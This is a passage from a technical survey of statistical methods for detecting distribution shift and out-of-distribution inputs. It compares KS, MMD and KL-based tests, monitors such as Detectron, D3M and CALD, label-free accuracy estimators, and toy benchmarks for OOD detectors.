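The distribution of the inputs can stay exactly the same while the rule that assigns their labels reverses. In training, an input belongs to class A if its first feature is positive and to class B otherwise, and the classifier has learned this rule perfectly. In use, every input has the opposite label, so the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 0.

When only the labels change, the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so every distance between them is zero apart from chance. This holds for single features, whole inputs and a network's embeddings. Grouping by predicted class doesn't help, because the predictions depend only on the inputs. Real cases are less extreme. For example, a hospital that changes its criteria for a diagnosis gives new labels to some patients whose measurements look the same as before.

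### A large shift that does no harm

Finally, suppose that both the true labels and the classifier depend only on feature one, and that feature two, which is independent of it, moves up by three standard deviations. The largest gap between the two ECDFs lies halfway between the old mean and the new one:

KS = Φ(1.5) − Φ(−1.5) = 0.87

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Ten new inputs would almost always be enough for a KS test to raise an alarm. But the classifier never used feature two, so its accuracy stays the same.

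| Shift | Largest per-feature KS | MMD² (σ = 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation falls to −0.9 | 0 | 0.059 | 77.5% → 65.0% |
| Labelling rule reverses | 0 | 0 | 100% → 0% |
| Unused feature moves by three standard deviations | 0.87 | 0.334 | unchanged |

No threshold on MMD² separates the harmful shifts from the harmless one. A threshold low enough to catch the change in correlation would also flag the shift in the unused feature, which has an MMD² more than five times as large.

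### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y is a product of two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first part, p(x), describes which inputs occur, and the second, p(y | x), describes how likely each label is for a given input. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays fixed. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Researchers who study data streams often call these virtual drift and real drift, terms that *What Changed?* (2026) describes as standard vocabulary. The change in correlation and the move of the unused feature are covariate shifts, and the reversed rule is a concept shift.

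Many real datasets change in both ways. Yu and colleagues report that covariate shift dominates in images and text, while concept shift is common in tabular data. They report that this is often because the table leaves out variables that affect the outcome. Suppose a hospital's table omits age and the hospital starts admitting older patients. The same recorded measurements may then go with a higher risk of death, which changes p(y | x) even though the biology is the same.

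### When a distance limits the loss of accuracy

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove an identity that accounts for all three examples. Let M be the mistake region, the set of input-label pairs that the classifier gets wrong. In plain terms, the identity is

accuracy before − accuracy after = P_new(M) − P_old(M)

A shift affects accuracy only if it moves probability into or out of the mistake region, M. When the correlation changes, inputs move to where the classifier makes more mistakes. When the rule reverses, all the probability moves into M because the labels change. When the unused feature moves, many inputs change but M gains no probability.

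The total variation distance does limit the loss of accuracy. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. M is one such set, so the loss of accuracy cannot exceed this distance. (The paper states a looser limit of twice the distance.) The actual loss may be far below the limit. For the unused feature, the total variation distance is 0.87, which would allow accuracy to fall by 87 percentage points, but the actual loss is zero.

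This bound also uses the total variation distance between distributions of input-label pairs, but an operator without labels can only estimate the distance between input distributions. Under covariate shift the two distances are equal, so the inputs are enough. Under concept shift, if the labeling rule reverses, the distance is 1 for input-label pairs and 0 for inputs.

Other distances need further assumptions to bound the change in accuracy. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong at input x, and suppose that e(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under covariate shift, accuracy cannot change by more than L times the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions, computed over all features together. But e(x) jumps wherever the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. If 80% of the inputs near some point of the boundary belong to class A, the classifier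 is wrong 20% of the time on one side and 80% on the other, so no finite L exists. Feature-by-feature distances give no such bound even when e(x) is smooth, as the correlation example shows.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A better statistic does not remove the need for assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an operator can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data only if the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p(y | x) uniquely. This holds even if the operator knows the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs exactly, so more unlabelled data can't replace the assumptions.

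They illustrate it with two Gaussian clusters, but a case with one yes-or-no feature is enough. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. In training, half the patients have flu, and fever occurs in 90% of flu patients and 40% of the others. The classifier is right 75% of the time. In use, the share of patients with a fever rises from 65% to 80%. There are at least two possible explanations:

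- Flu has become more common, while the share of flu patients with a fever has not changed. Researchers call this label shift. Flu patients must now make up 80% of the total, and accuracy rises to 84%.
- Fever has become more common, while the chance of flu given a fever has not changed. This is covariate shift, and accuracy falls to about 73%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, and so is every distance computed from them. A method that is right in one case must therefore be wrong in the other. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes a similar point about training, with an example where no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can determine which of two features a classifier should use.

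*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility to classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The set should contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%, for every class. If the shift can be of any kind, unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot determine how large the sets need to be. A classifier can still reach the chosen rate by returning every label, but such sets are useless.

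Labels from the new data solve the problem, and Han and colleagues calculate how many their method needs. With K classes, a target rate of 1 − α and a permitted failure probability of δ, each class needs at least

m = log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α)

labelled examples before the method can return anything more useful than every label. For ten classes, 90% coverage and δ = 10%, this comes to 51 per class. Precise sets need more, and the number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

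### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Several recent monitors are designed to detect lost accuracy rather than any change in the data, and many of them rely on disagreement between models. Detectron (2023) trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new inputs but agree with it on the training data. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Detectron flags a shift as harmful if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on familiar inputs. The reasoning is that a critic can rarely disagree on familiar inputs, because the training data determine the right answers there.

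The method can still flag a harmless shift as harmful. In the unused-feature example, a critic could match the classifier's predictions whenever feature two is below 2 and disagree with them whenever it is above 2. The critic would then agree with the classifier on 98% of the training inputs and disagree on 84% of the new ones. It would be wrong each time it disagreed, but the unlabelled data would not show this.

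Nguyen and colleagues built D3M, a monitor that doesn't require training a critic, for settings such as the hospital mortality model. It draws many plausible versions of the network's final layer and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main prediction. An unusually high rate triggers an alarm. When they trained the model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on later patients, its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms.

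They also compared monitors on shifts that do reduce accuracy, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. One test used CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. With batches of 50 photographs, the two monitors based on disagreement, Detectron and D3M, detected the shift in 83% and 74% of trials. A version of MMD with a learned kernel detected it in 5%, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance in 4%. But on heart-disease records from different hospitals, also in batches of 50, a monitor that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones detected 98% of shifts, compared with 82% for Detectron and 69% for D3M.

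*When to Trust a PFN* reports a larger comparison that also includes harmless shifts. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model trained on millions of synthetic tables that can classify the rows of a new table after reading labelled examples from it. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the PFN to stay correct on some labelled familiar rows while changing its original predictions on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the PFN's loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere, the PFN can meet both goals and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than 95% of the losses it recorded on batches without a shift.

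Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two PFNs, TabICL and TabPFN, on 14 real shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. The table shows their published alarm rates averaged over each group.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
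| Nearest neighbour | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis | 64% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 39% |
| Classifier's own confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

The nearest-neighbour monitor raised alarms equally often on harmful and benign shifts, and the Mahalanobis monitor raised them more often on benign ones. On tabular income data, the classifier's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet MMD, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis all raised an alarm every time. CALD with TabICL has the best combination of alarm rates on the two kinds of shift, but its lead over the classifier's own confidence, a much simpler signal, comes entirely from fewer alarms on benign shifts. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate using data from the known shifts, which a real operator would not have, though they report similar average detection with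 a fixed learning rate.

The CALD paper also tests the method on two-dimensional Gaussian toy data in which harm and novelty vary independently. Rotating the class boundary lowered accuracy, but moving the inputs along the boundary did not. As the harmful change grew, CALD's AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1.0. It stayed near 0.5 for a harmless move of 0.7 standard deviations, but harmless moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations set off the alarm. CALD would therefore probably raise a false alarm when the unused feature moves by three. The paper concludes that no monitor that uses only features can perfectly separate harm from novelty, and it places concept shift outside CALD's scope.

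### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more ambitious goal is to estimate the accuracy itself. Yu and colleagues describe an early method by Deng and colleagues that learns from examples how to predict accuracy from the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two datasets. An operator needs several labeled, shifted datasets to use this method, and the relationship learned from them has to hold for the next shift.

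Garg and colleagues tested that requirement using the drop in a classifier's average confidence in place of a distance. They fitted a line from this drop to accuracy on labelled shifts, then applied it to images of animal types missing from the training data. The line's estimates were off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 without the line, but the remaining error shows that the relationship between the drop in confidence and accuracy had changed.

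Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) needs no labelled examples from shifted data. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on held-out training data. ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those inputs fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.7, ATC estimates the new accuracy at 75%. On natural variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence. When the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, estimates using the better measure were off by 7 to 18 points.

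Another toy dataset, used to analyze ATC, has one feature that always determines the class and a second that is correlated with it in training. Garg and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier that gives the reliable feature positive weight, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy no matter how the second feature's correlation with the class changes. But ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks in the new data, and a test of only the first kind of shift would miss this failure.

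Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, add a second opinion. Their method, FRAP, combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, and uses the mixture in place of the missing labels. They assume covariate shift and compare methods over 18 image test settings:

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
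|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |
| COTT, which uses optimal transport | 6.7 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |

A version of FRAP with another general model, SigLIP, and a fixed scaling had an even lower error, 5.7 points. But when Li and colleagues replaced the general model's predictions with random ones, the error was only 8.1 points, slightly lower than ATC's. Much of FRAP's performance therefore seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold, and less from the general model's predictions. An average error of about six points is also larger than the 4.8-point loss that counted as harmful in the CALD tests. Those tests used different data, but an operator who cares about losses of that size could not rely on FRAP's estimate alone.

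### One warning among several

Farhad and colleagues, who developed SafeML, call monitors of this kind building blocks and write that they will "hardly be the silver bullet". They expect a safety argument to combine many measures, some applied during development and others while the system runs. This defence is reasonable because a distance can reveal a broken sensor or a new group of patients long before any labels arrive, and a permutation test limits its false alarm rate.

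An alarm is less informative the more often harmless shifts also trigger it. Suppose that half of all shifts are harmful and that the average alarm rates from the 14 real shifts apply. An MMD alarm then raises the probability that a shift is harmful from 50% to only 53%, while an alarm from CALD with TabICL raises it to 69%. An MMD alarm is good evidence that the inputs have changed, but almost no evidence that the classifier has become worse.

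Combining several warnings helps only if they fail on different shifts. Monitors that use only inputs and predictions all fail when the labelling rule changes, so adding more of them doesn't help in that case. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes an approach by Amoukou and colleagues that avoids labels by training a model to predict the classifier's errors. According to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the false alarm guarantees of this kind of method depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. That paper instead combines a few labels with many unlabelled inputs, and reports faster and more accurate monitoring than with either alone.

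A distance monitor is therefore best used as a prompt to collect labels, alongside a small random sample that the operator labels whether or not an alarm sounds. The random sample is necessary because a concept shift may never trigger the alarm. In the correlation example, 100 labelled inputs would give the new accuracy with a standard error of about five percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall of 12.5 points in most cases. When the labelling rule reverses, one label is enough to reveal the change, because the classifier had never been wrong before.

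## How do dimension and sample size decide a toy result?

Most of the toy datasets described so far have two features, while a ResNet-18 embedding has 512. A researcher who adds features to toy data must decide how the size of the shift should change with the number of features, and that decision can determine whether a test appears to work.

### Two simulations with opposite results

Reddi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2014 by comparing two simulations published in 2012 by Arthur Gretton and colleagues, who developed the MMD test. Both simulations used two spherical Gaussians with the same variance and different means. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the means differed in every coordinate, as in a shift of (1, 1, ..., 1), and adding dimensions barely affected the test's power. In *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests*, they differed in one coordinate, as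 in a shift of (1, 0, ..., 0), and power fell quickly as dimensions were added. Neither paper explained why it used its particular shift.

The two designs are identical in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, the means are 10 standard deviations apart in the first design and still one apart in the second.

Reddi and colleagues measured the difference between the designs with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q have densities p and q, it is

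KL(P, Q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx

This is the average, over points drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the point is under P than under Q. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction, it simplifies to

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ²

With σ = 1, moving one coordinate by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 in any number of dimensions. Moving all d coordinates by 1 gives d/2, which is 50 at 100 dimensions. A single point then typically gives odds of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1, in favour of the correct distribution, compared with 1.6 to 1 when only one coordinate moves. As expected from these odds, the test kept its power when every coordinate moved.

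### Fair alternatives

Reddi and colleagues proposed that simulations use "fair alternatives", pairs of distributions whose KL divergence stays fixed as the dimension grows. By this standard, a mean shift of (1, 0, ..., 0) is fair, while (1, 1, ..., 1) makes the problem artificially easier. They use the divergence only to calibrate simulations and do not suggest that a monitor should estimate it from data.

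KL was chosen because it limits the power of any test. *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing* (2026) uses an argument of this kind. The training sample has the same distribution whether or not a shift has occurred, so only the n new points provide evidence, and their total divergence is n × KL. By a standard inequality, a test's power can exceed its false alarm rate by at most √(n × KL/2). With 100 new points and a divergence of 0.0001 per point, the limit is 0.07, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate can have at most about 12% power.

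Reddi and colleagues ran MMD on three pairs of distributions with a fixed divergence:

- Two Gaussians had means one unit apart along one coordinate. Power fell with dimension at every kernel bandwidth they tried.
- Two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussians, differed by the same shift. Power again fell at every bandwidth.
- Two Gaussians had the same mean, but one coordinate had a variance of 4 in one distribution and 1 in the other. The result was the same.

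The bandwidth γ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar (γ² replaces σ in the earlier formula for the Gaussian kernel). A common choice, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between pairs of points. No other bandwidth gave higher power for the shifted Gaussians, but much larger ones did for the Laplace distributions. This is probably because the median heuristic uses straight-line distance, which grows with √d, while the Laplace kernel in the paper's proofs adds up the differences along all coordinates, a sum that grows with d. With the heuristic's γ, almost every pair of points therefore counts as dissimilar when d is large.

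### An accurate distance can make a weak test

The error in estimating MMD shrinks as 1/√n whatever the dimension, which led some researchers to believe that MMD does not suffer in high dimensions. But a small estimation error does not guarantee that the test has power. Reddi and colleagues showed that when the divergence is fixed, MMD² itself falls towards zero as the dimension d grows, at best in proportion to 1/d. At 1,000 dimensions, a program that always returned zero would estimate MMD² for the shifted Gaussians to within 0.0004 but would never detect the shift.

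A test has to distinguish the distance from values that arise by chance. The table shows both for Gaussians whose means differ by (1, 0, ..., 0), with 100 points per sample and the median bandwidth.

| Dimensions | True MMD² | Standard deviation from chance, no shift | Approximate power at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0032 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 91% |
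| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 | 31% |

The chance variation shrinks too, but only as 1/√d, so the true distance gradually sinks into it. The powers come from a formula that Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived for differences in means. If Ψ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, then for round clouds

power ≈ Φ( [nΨ²/√8 − 1.645√d] / √(d + nΨ²) )

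where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. Their proof requires a bandwidth well above the median, but their simulations support the formula at the median as well.

The formula contains no bandwidth. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) explains why for a faster version of MMD that compares each point with only a few others. Once the bandwidth is at least of order √d, widening it shrinks MMD² and its chance variation by the same factor. Power depends on the ratio of the two, so a small MMD² alone does not explain the loss of power.

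With 100 points and 100 dimensions, the faster version of MMD has about 10% power on the same shift, compared with 91% for full MMD. The 2012 paper that moved one coordinate was mainly about this faster version, so the two conflicting simulations may have differed in more than the position of the mean.

### Is a fixed divergence fair?

Holding the divergence fixed keeps the problem equally hard in any dimension for someone who knows both distributions. That person would look only at the coordinate that moves and ignore the other 999. An operator does not know where a shift will appear and has to search all 1,000.

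In a 2015 paper, Ramdas and colleagues proved that no test has higher worst-case power than MMD when the samples come from round Gaussians and the shift has a known length but an unknown direction. Because every test has to search for that direction, its worst-case power at a fixed divergence falls as dimensions are added. The decline in power that Reddi and colleagues found for shifted means was therefore due more to the difficulty of the problem than to a defect in kernels.

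The worst direction for a shift depends on the test, and it is not always (1, 0, ..., 0). Suppose a monitor runs a KS test on each of 1,000 features, with the Bonferroni correction and 100 points per sample. It raises an alarm only if the KS distance on some feature reaches about 0.33. A shift of one standard deviation in one feature has a true KS distance of 0.38, and the monitor detects it at least 80% of the time, compared with 31% for MMD. If the same total shift is spread evenly over all the features, each moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. The KS monitor then raises hardly more alarms than it would without a shift, while MMD's power is still 31%. Both designs have a divergence of 0.5, but the KS monitor does better on the first and MMD does better on the second.

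Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, describe the same trade-off for tests that combine evidence across features. Summing the evidence can dilute a few strong differences, while taking the maximum can miss many weak ones. Their procedure computes both and combines the p-values. It compares only marginal distributions, so it isn't guaranteed to detect a change in correlation alone. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) instead presents a test that learns projections using few features, on the grounds that high-dimensional differences are often concentrated in a few of them.

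Another objection to fair alternatives is that real shifts may grow with dimension. Fog in front of a camera changes nearly every pixel, so a camera with more pixels collects more evidence of it. A single faulty sensor changes only one reading, no matter how many other sensors there are. Keeping the divergence fixed as dimension grows is as much a choice as letting it grow, and it suits the faulty sensor better than the fog.

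Correlation between features also affects the choice. Suppose 100 features each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, as neighbouring pixels might. Moving all of them by 1 gives a divergence of 0.55, instead of the 50 it would give without correlation, because the features mostly repeat one another. Moving only one of them by 1 gives about 5, because that feature no longer matches the rest. Moving every feature, the design that looked artificially easy, therefore produces a shift that is harder to detect than moving just one.

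In 2014 simulations, Ramdas and colleagues showed that an experiment's design can determine its result. They used the same low-compute version of MMD and raised the dimension from 40 to 200.

| Points per sample | Distance between means | KL divergence | Power as dimension rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.1 | falls |
| 50 | d^¼ | √d/2 | stays level |
| d | 2 | 2 | stays level |
| d | 0.3√d | 0.045d | rises |

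A researcher could publish any one of these rows as evidence of how the test performs in high dimensions. The second row suggests making the divergence grow with √d, as a compromise between the two 2012 designs. This growth roughly offsets the added difficulty of searching for an unknown direction.

A test can lose power even as the divergence grows. Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional two-sample testing*, shifted every coordinate of a Gaussian by 0.5 and drew 20 points per sample. The divergence is d/8, so it reached 256 at their highest dimension, 2,048. Yet the power of the rank energy test, an existing method, fell rapidly as the dimension grew. That test matches each data point to a reference point inside a cube to minimize the total squared distance. In high dimensions, all the possible matchings have almost the same total, so the chosen one is nearly random and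 carries little information about the samples.

KL divergence also cannot calibrate every shift. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) drew points from the surfaces of two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.02. The surfaces never meet, so the KL divergence is infinite in every dimension. With 100 points per sample, an MMD test using several bandwidths detected the difference in 10% of runs at 50 dimensions and 88% at 1,500.

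### Which differences survive in high dimensions

Later work asked what kinds of difference MMD can detect when data have many features. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, found that the answer depends on how fast the sample size grows relative to the dimension p:

- If it grows more slowly than √p, MMD detects differences in the means and in the total variance.
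- If it grows more slowly than p^1.5, MMD mainly detects differences in the means and covariances.
- Faster growth brings in further properties of the distributions, such as skewness.

These are rates of growth and not cut-offs for a particular dataset, but they show why a two-feature success may not carry over. The change in correlation that MMD detected easily in the two-feature example leaves the means and the total variance as they were. With many features and few points, MMD could miss a change of that kind. Santoro and Panaretos found an example with 500 features, where the correlation between every pair rose from 0.5 to 0.7. With 100 points per sample, the MMD test raised an alarm in 8% of runs, hardly more than its false alarm rate. (Yan and Zhang's theorem excludes correlations this widespread, so the result is only in line with it.)

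Santoro and Panaretos' test, KLR, detected that change in every run. MMD turns each point into a long list of similarities and compares the average lists of the two samples. KLR also compares how the entries in those lists vary together. It treats each sample's lists as Gaussian and measures a smoothed KL divergence between the two Gaussians, then uses a permutation test to set the threshold.

The table compares its power with that of the MMD test at several bandwidths, on two shifts that affect a fixed number of features. Each sample has 100 points.

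| Dimensions | Two means move by 1: MMD | Two means move by 1: KLR | Five variances triple: MMD | Five variances triple: KLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 250 | 91% | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| 500 | 72% | 77% | 45% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 56% | 26% | 98% |
| 1,500 | 35% | 34% | 17% | 83% |

Both shifts are fair by Reddi and colleagues' definition, because the extra features add nothing to the divergence. The newer test gains little power when the means shift, as the 2015 bound would suggest, but a great deal when the variances shift. This means that much of the power MMD lost on the variance shift was recoverable.

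Ghosh and colleagues also proposed tests that link every point to another point so that the total distance is as small as possible, then report a difference if few links cross between the samples. They prove that power approaches 100% as the dimension grows, even with a fixed number of points. But the proof for their main tests requires the average difference per feature to stay above zero. With (1, 0, ..., 0), the average squared difference is 1/d, which shrinks to zero as d grows, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A claim that a test "gains power in high dimensions" may therefore depend on the kind of design that Reddi and colleagues called unfair.

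### The effect of sample size

Sample size can change a toy result even when there is only one feature. For two samples of n points each, the KS test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the distance exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

The table gives this critical value for three sample sizes, along with the shift in a Gaussian's mean that produces a true KS distance of the same size. The last column shows what happens if a researcher raises an alarm at any distance of 0.10 or more, regardless of sample size.

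| Points per sample | Critical KS distance | Equivalent mean shift (standard deviations) | False alarm rate with a fixed threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 97% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 | almost 0% |

A KS distance of 0.10 is unremarkable with 50 points but very strong evidence of a shift with 2,000, so a threshold tuned on toy samples of one size is unsafe to use on samples of another. The 5% test adjusts for sample size, but it detects smaller shifts as the sample grows. With 2,000 points, it will often detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which may be too small to matter to the classifier.

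A larger sample can also offset the loss of power in higher dimensions. In the example where MMD's power fell from 91% at 100 dimensions to 31% at 1,000, raising the sample size from 100 to about 280 would restore it to 91%. A simulation with 10,000 points per sample may therefore show no loss of power at dimensions where a monitor with a batch of 50 would fail.

### No-shift runs, graded shifts and several dimensions

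*A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) is a useful model for a toy experiment. It tests Gaussians with a shifted mean, Gaussians with a changed variance, and pairs with no difference. It generates 500 datasets at each sample size, and another 500 at each dimension with the sample size held at 10,000.

The no-shift condition has to be repeated at each sample size and dimension, because a test's false alarm rate can depend on both. For the faster version of MMD, the 2014 theory guarantees only that the false alarm rate is within 20/√n of its target. For samples under 400, that margin exceeds 100 percentage points, so the actual rate has to be measured by simulation. A permutation test controls the rate by construction, so its no-shift runs mainly check that the program works. Santoro and Panaretos ran KLR in 40 no-shift conditions with a target of 5%. The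 false alarm rate was between 2% and 6% in 39 conditions and 10% in the remaining one. With 40 conditions, a single rate of 10% could be chance, and rerunning that condition with new samples would settle it.

Toy datasets need shifts of several sizes because all tests perform alike when the shift is very small or very large. Santoro and Panaretos changed the rate at which correlation varies between distant features, in five steps. At the smallest step, 0.005, no test they compared raised an alarm in more than 4% of runs. At the largest, 0.075, KLR and two versions of MMD each raised one in 94% to 100% of runs. At 0.05, the rate was 100% for KLR but 70% and 26% for the MMD versions, a difference that testing only the largest step would have missed.

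Testing in several dimensions shows whether a result holds only for low-dimensional data. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) does this with a relative of the XOR data, a checkerboard in which two distributions with the same mean occupy alternate corners of a cube. With 100 points per sample, one family of kernels could no longer detect the difference by 16 dimensions. In 16 dimensions, each distribution is spread over 32,768 corners, so most corners contain no points. Researchers who extend a toy dataset this way should also report whether the shift affects one feature or all of them, because that choice alone can reverse the ranking of MMD and feature-by-feature KS tests.

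## Which unfamiliar inputs can distance-based detectors recognise?

A shift monitor can make up for a weak distance by using more inputs, but an OOD detector scores each input separately, so its distance needs to be large wherever training data are absent.

Distance-based detectors are hard to test on real photographs because people disagree about which inputs should count as unfamiliar. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise dogs from photographs. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a new breed both differ from the training data, but benchmarks use different criteria to decide whether either is out-of-distribution. A detector's score therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's creators labelled such images. For this reason, Tyree and colleagues used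 toy data and built phepy around three examples that they could define exactly and plot.

### Three examples and four detectors

The examples test different kinds of structure:

- In the line example, two groups of points lie along a straight line in the plane, with a gap between them. Inputs off the line are OOD.
- In the circle example, the points lie around the edge of a circle that a sine wave has made wavy, and the middle is empty. Inputs away from the edge are OOD.
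- In the constant-feature example, each input has ten features, and one of them has the same value throughout training. Inputs with any other value of that feature are OOD. Tyree and colleagues call this example the haystack, because the ID inputs occupy a very thin slice of the space.

Each example also has a target number for a model to predict. In the first two, the target depends only on the position along the line or the edge.

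Tyree and colleagues compared nine detectors. Four of them show most of what the benchmark found:

- The Mahalanobis detector uses a single mean and covariance for all the training points.
- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of training points around an input with the density around that input's nearest neighbours. An input in a much emptier place than its neighbours gets a high score.
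- A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts the target and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty grows away from the training inputs, so it can serve as a score for unfamiliarity.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, here to a single number, and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on ID inputs alone, it tends to reconstruct other inputs badly. The detector takes the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction errors.

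The table gives their AUROC on each example.

| Detector | Line | Circle | Constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | **0.999** | 0.637 | 0.455 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.827 | **0.999** | 0.558 |
| Gaussian process | 0.878 | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis on autoencoder errors | 0.876 | 0.971 | **0.999** |

A different detector is best on each example. Tyree and colleagues recommend the last two as the most general, since neither fails badly on any example. The Gaussian process is slow because its computation grows with the cube of the number of training points. Even though they trained it on only a tenth of the points, it took about 600 seconds to score the test inputs for the line, compared with 0.05 seconds for the Mahalanobis detector.

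### A ring with an empty middle

A plain circle is enough to explain the Mahalanobis detector's low score on the second example. Suppose the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the centre of the circle, where there are no points. Each coordinate has a variance of ½ and the two are uncorrelated, so the distance of an input x is

D(x) = √2 × ‖x‖

The distance is 0 at the centre of the circle and 1.41 on the circle. The detector therefore rates every input inside the circle as more familiar than any training point, and the empty centre as the most familiar of all.

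The detector still scores above 0.5 because it ranks the inputs outside the ring correctly. For a thin ring, AUROC is the share of OOD test inputs that lie outside it. If the test inputs fill a square that extends a distance a from the centre in each direction, and a is at least 1, then

AUROC = 1 − π/(4a²)

The score is 0.65 with a = 1.5 and 0.91 with a = 3. A researcher could therefore raise it by testing on a larger square, without changing how the detector treats the middle of the ring. The precision that Tyree and colleagues report shows the failure more clearly. Only 7% of the total confidence that the Mahalanobis detector assigns across the plane falls on ID inputs, compared with 94% for LOF. LOF does well here because it uses only the neighbourhood of each input, not the overall mean.

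One remedy is to split the training data into clusters. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster and uses the smallest Mahalanobis distance. On the plain circle, the result depends on the number of clusters. If two clusters each cover half the ring, the centre's distance is 2.1 and the training points' distances range from 1.0 to 2.5, so the detector still can't distinguish the centre from the training points. With eight equal arcs, the centre's distance is 43 and no training point's distance exceeds 3.

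Dua and colleagues also found that the method worked poorly for some numbers of clusters on their own two-dimensional data. They therefore averaged the scores over 12 cluster counts from 1 to 32, and the averaged detector detected all the OOD points in their toy plots.

The ring disproves any general claim that the Mahalanobis distance is large wherever training data are missing, and shows why such a claim fails. But it doesn't measure how often a real network's embeddings surround an empty region. In one test on real data, using more clusters made little difference. Dua and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from X-rays in a bone-age dataset, then changed the brightness of the images. Averaged over 20 brightness settings, AUROC was 0.821 for the ordinary Mahalanobis detector with one Gaussian per class, 0.817 with eight clusters and 0.820 with the averaged scores.

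### A feature that never varied in training

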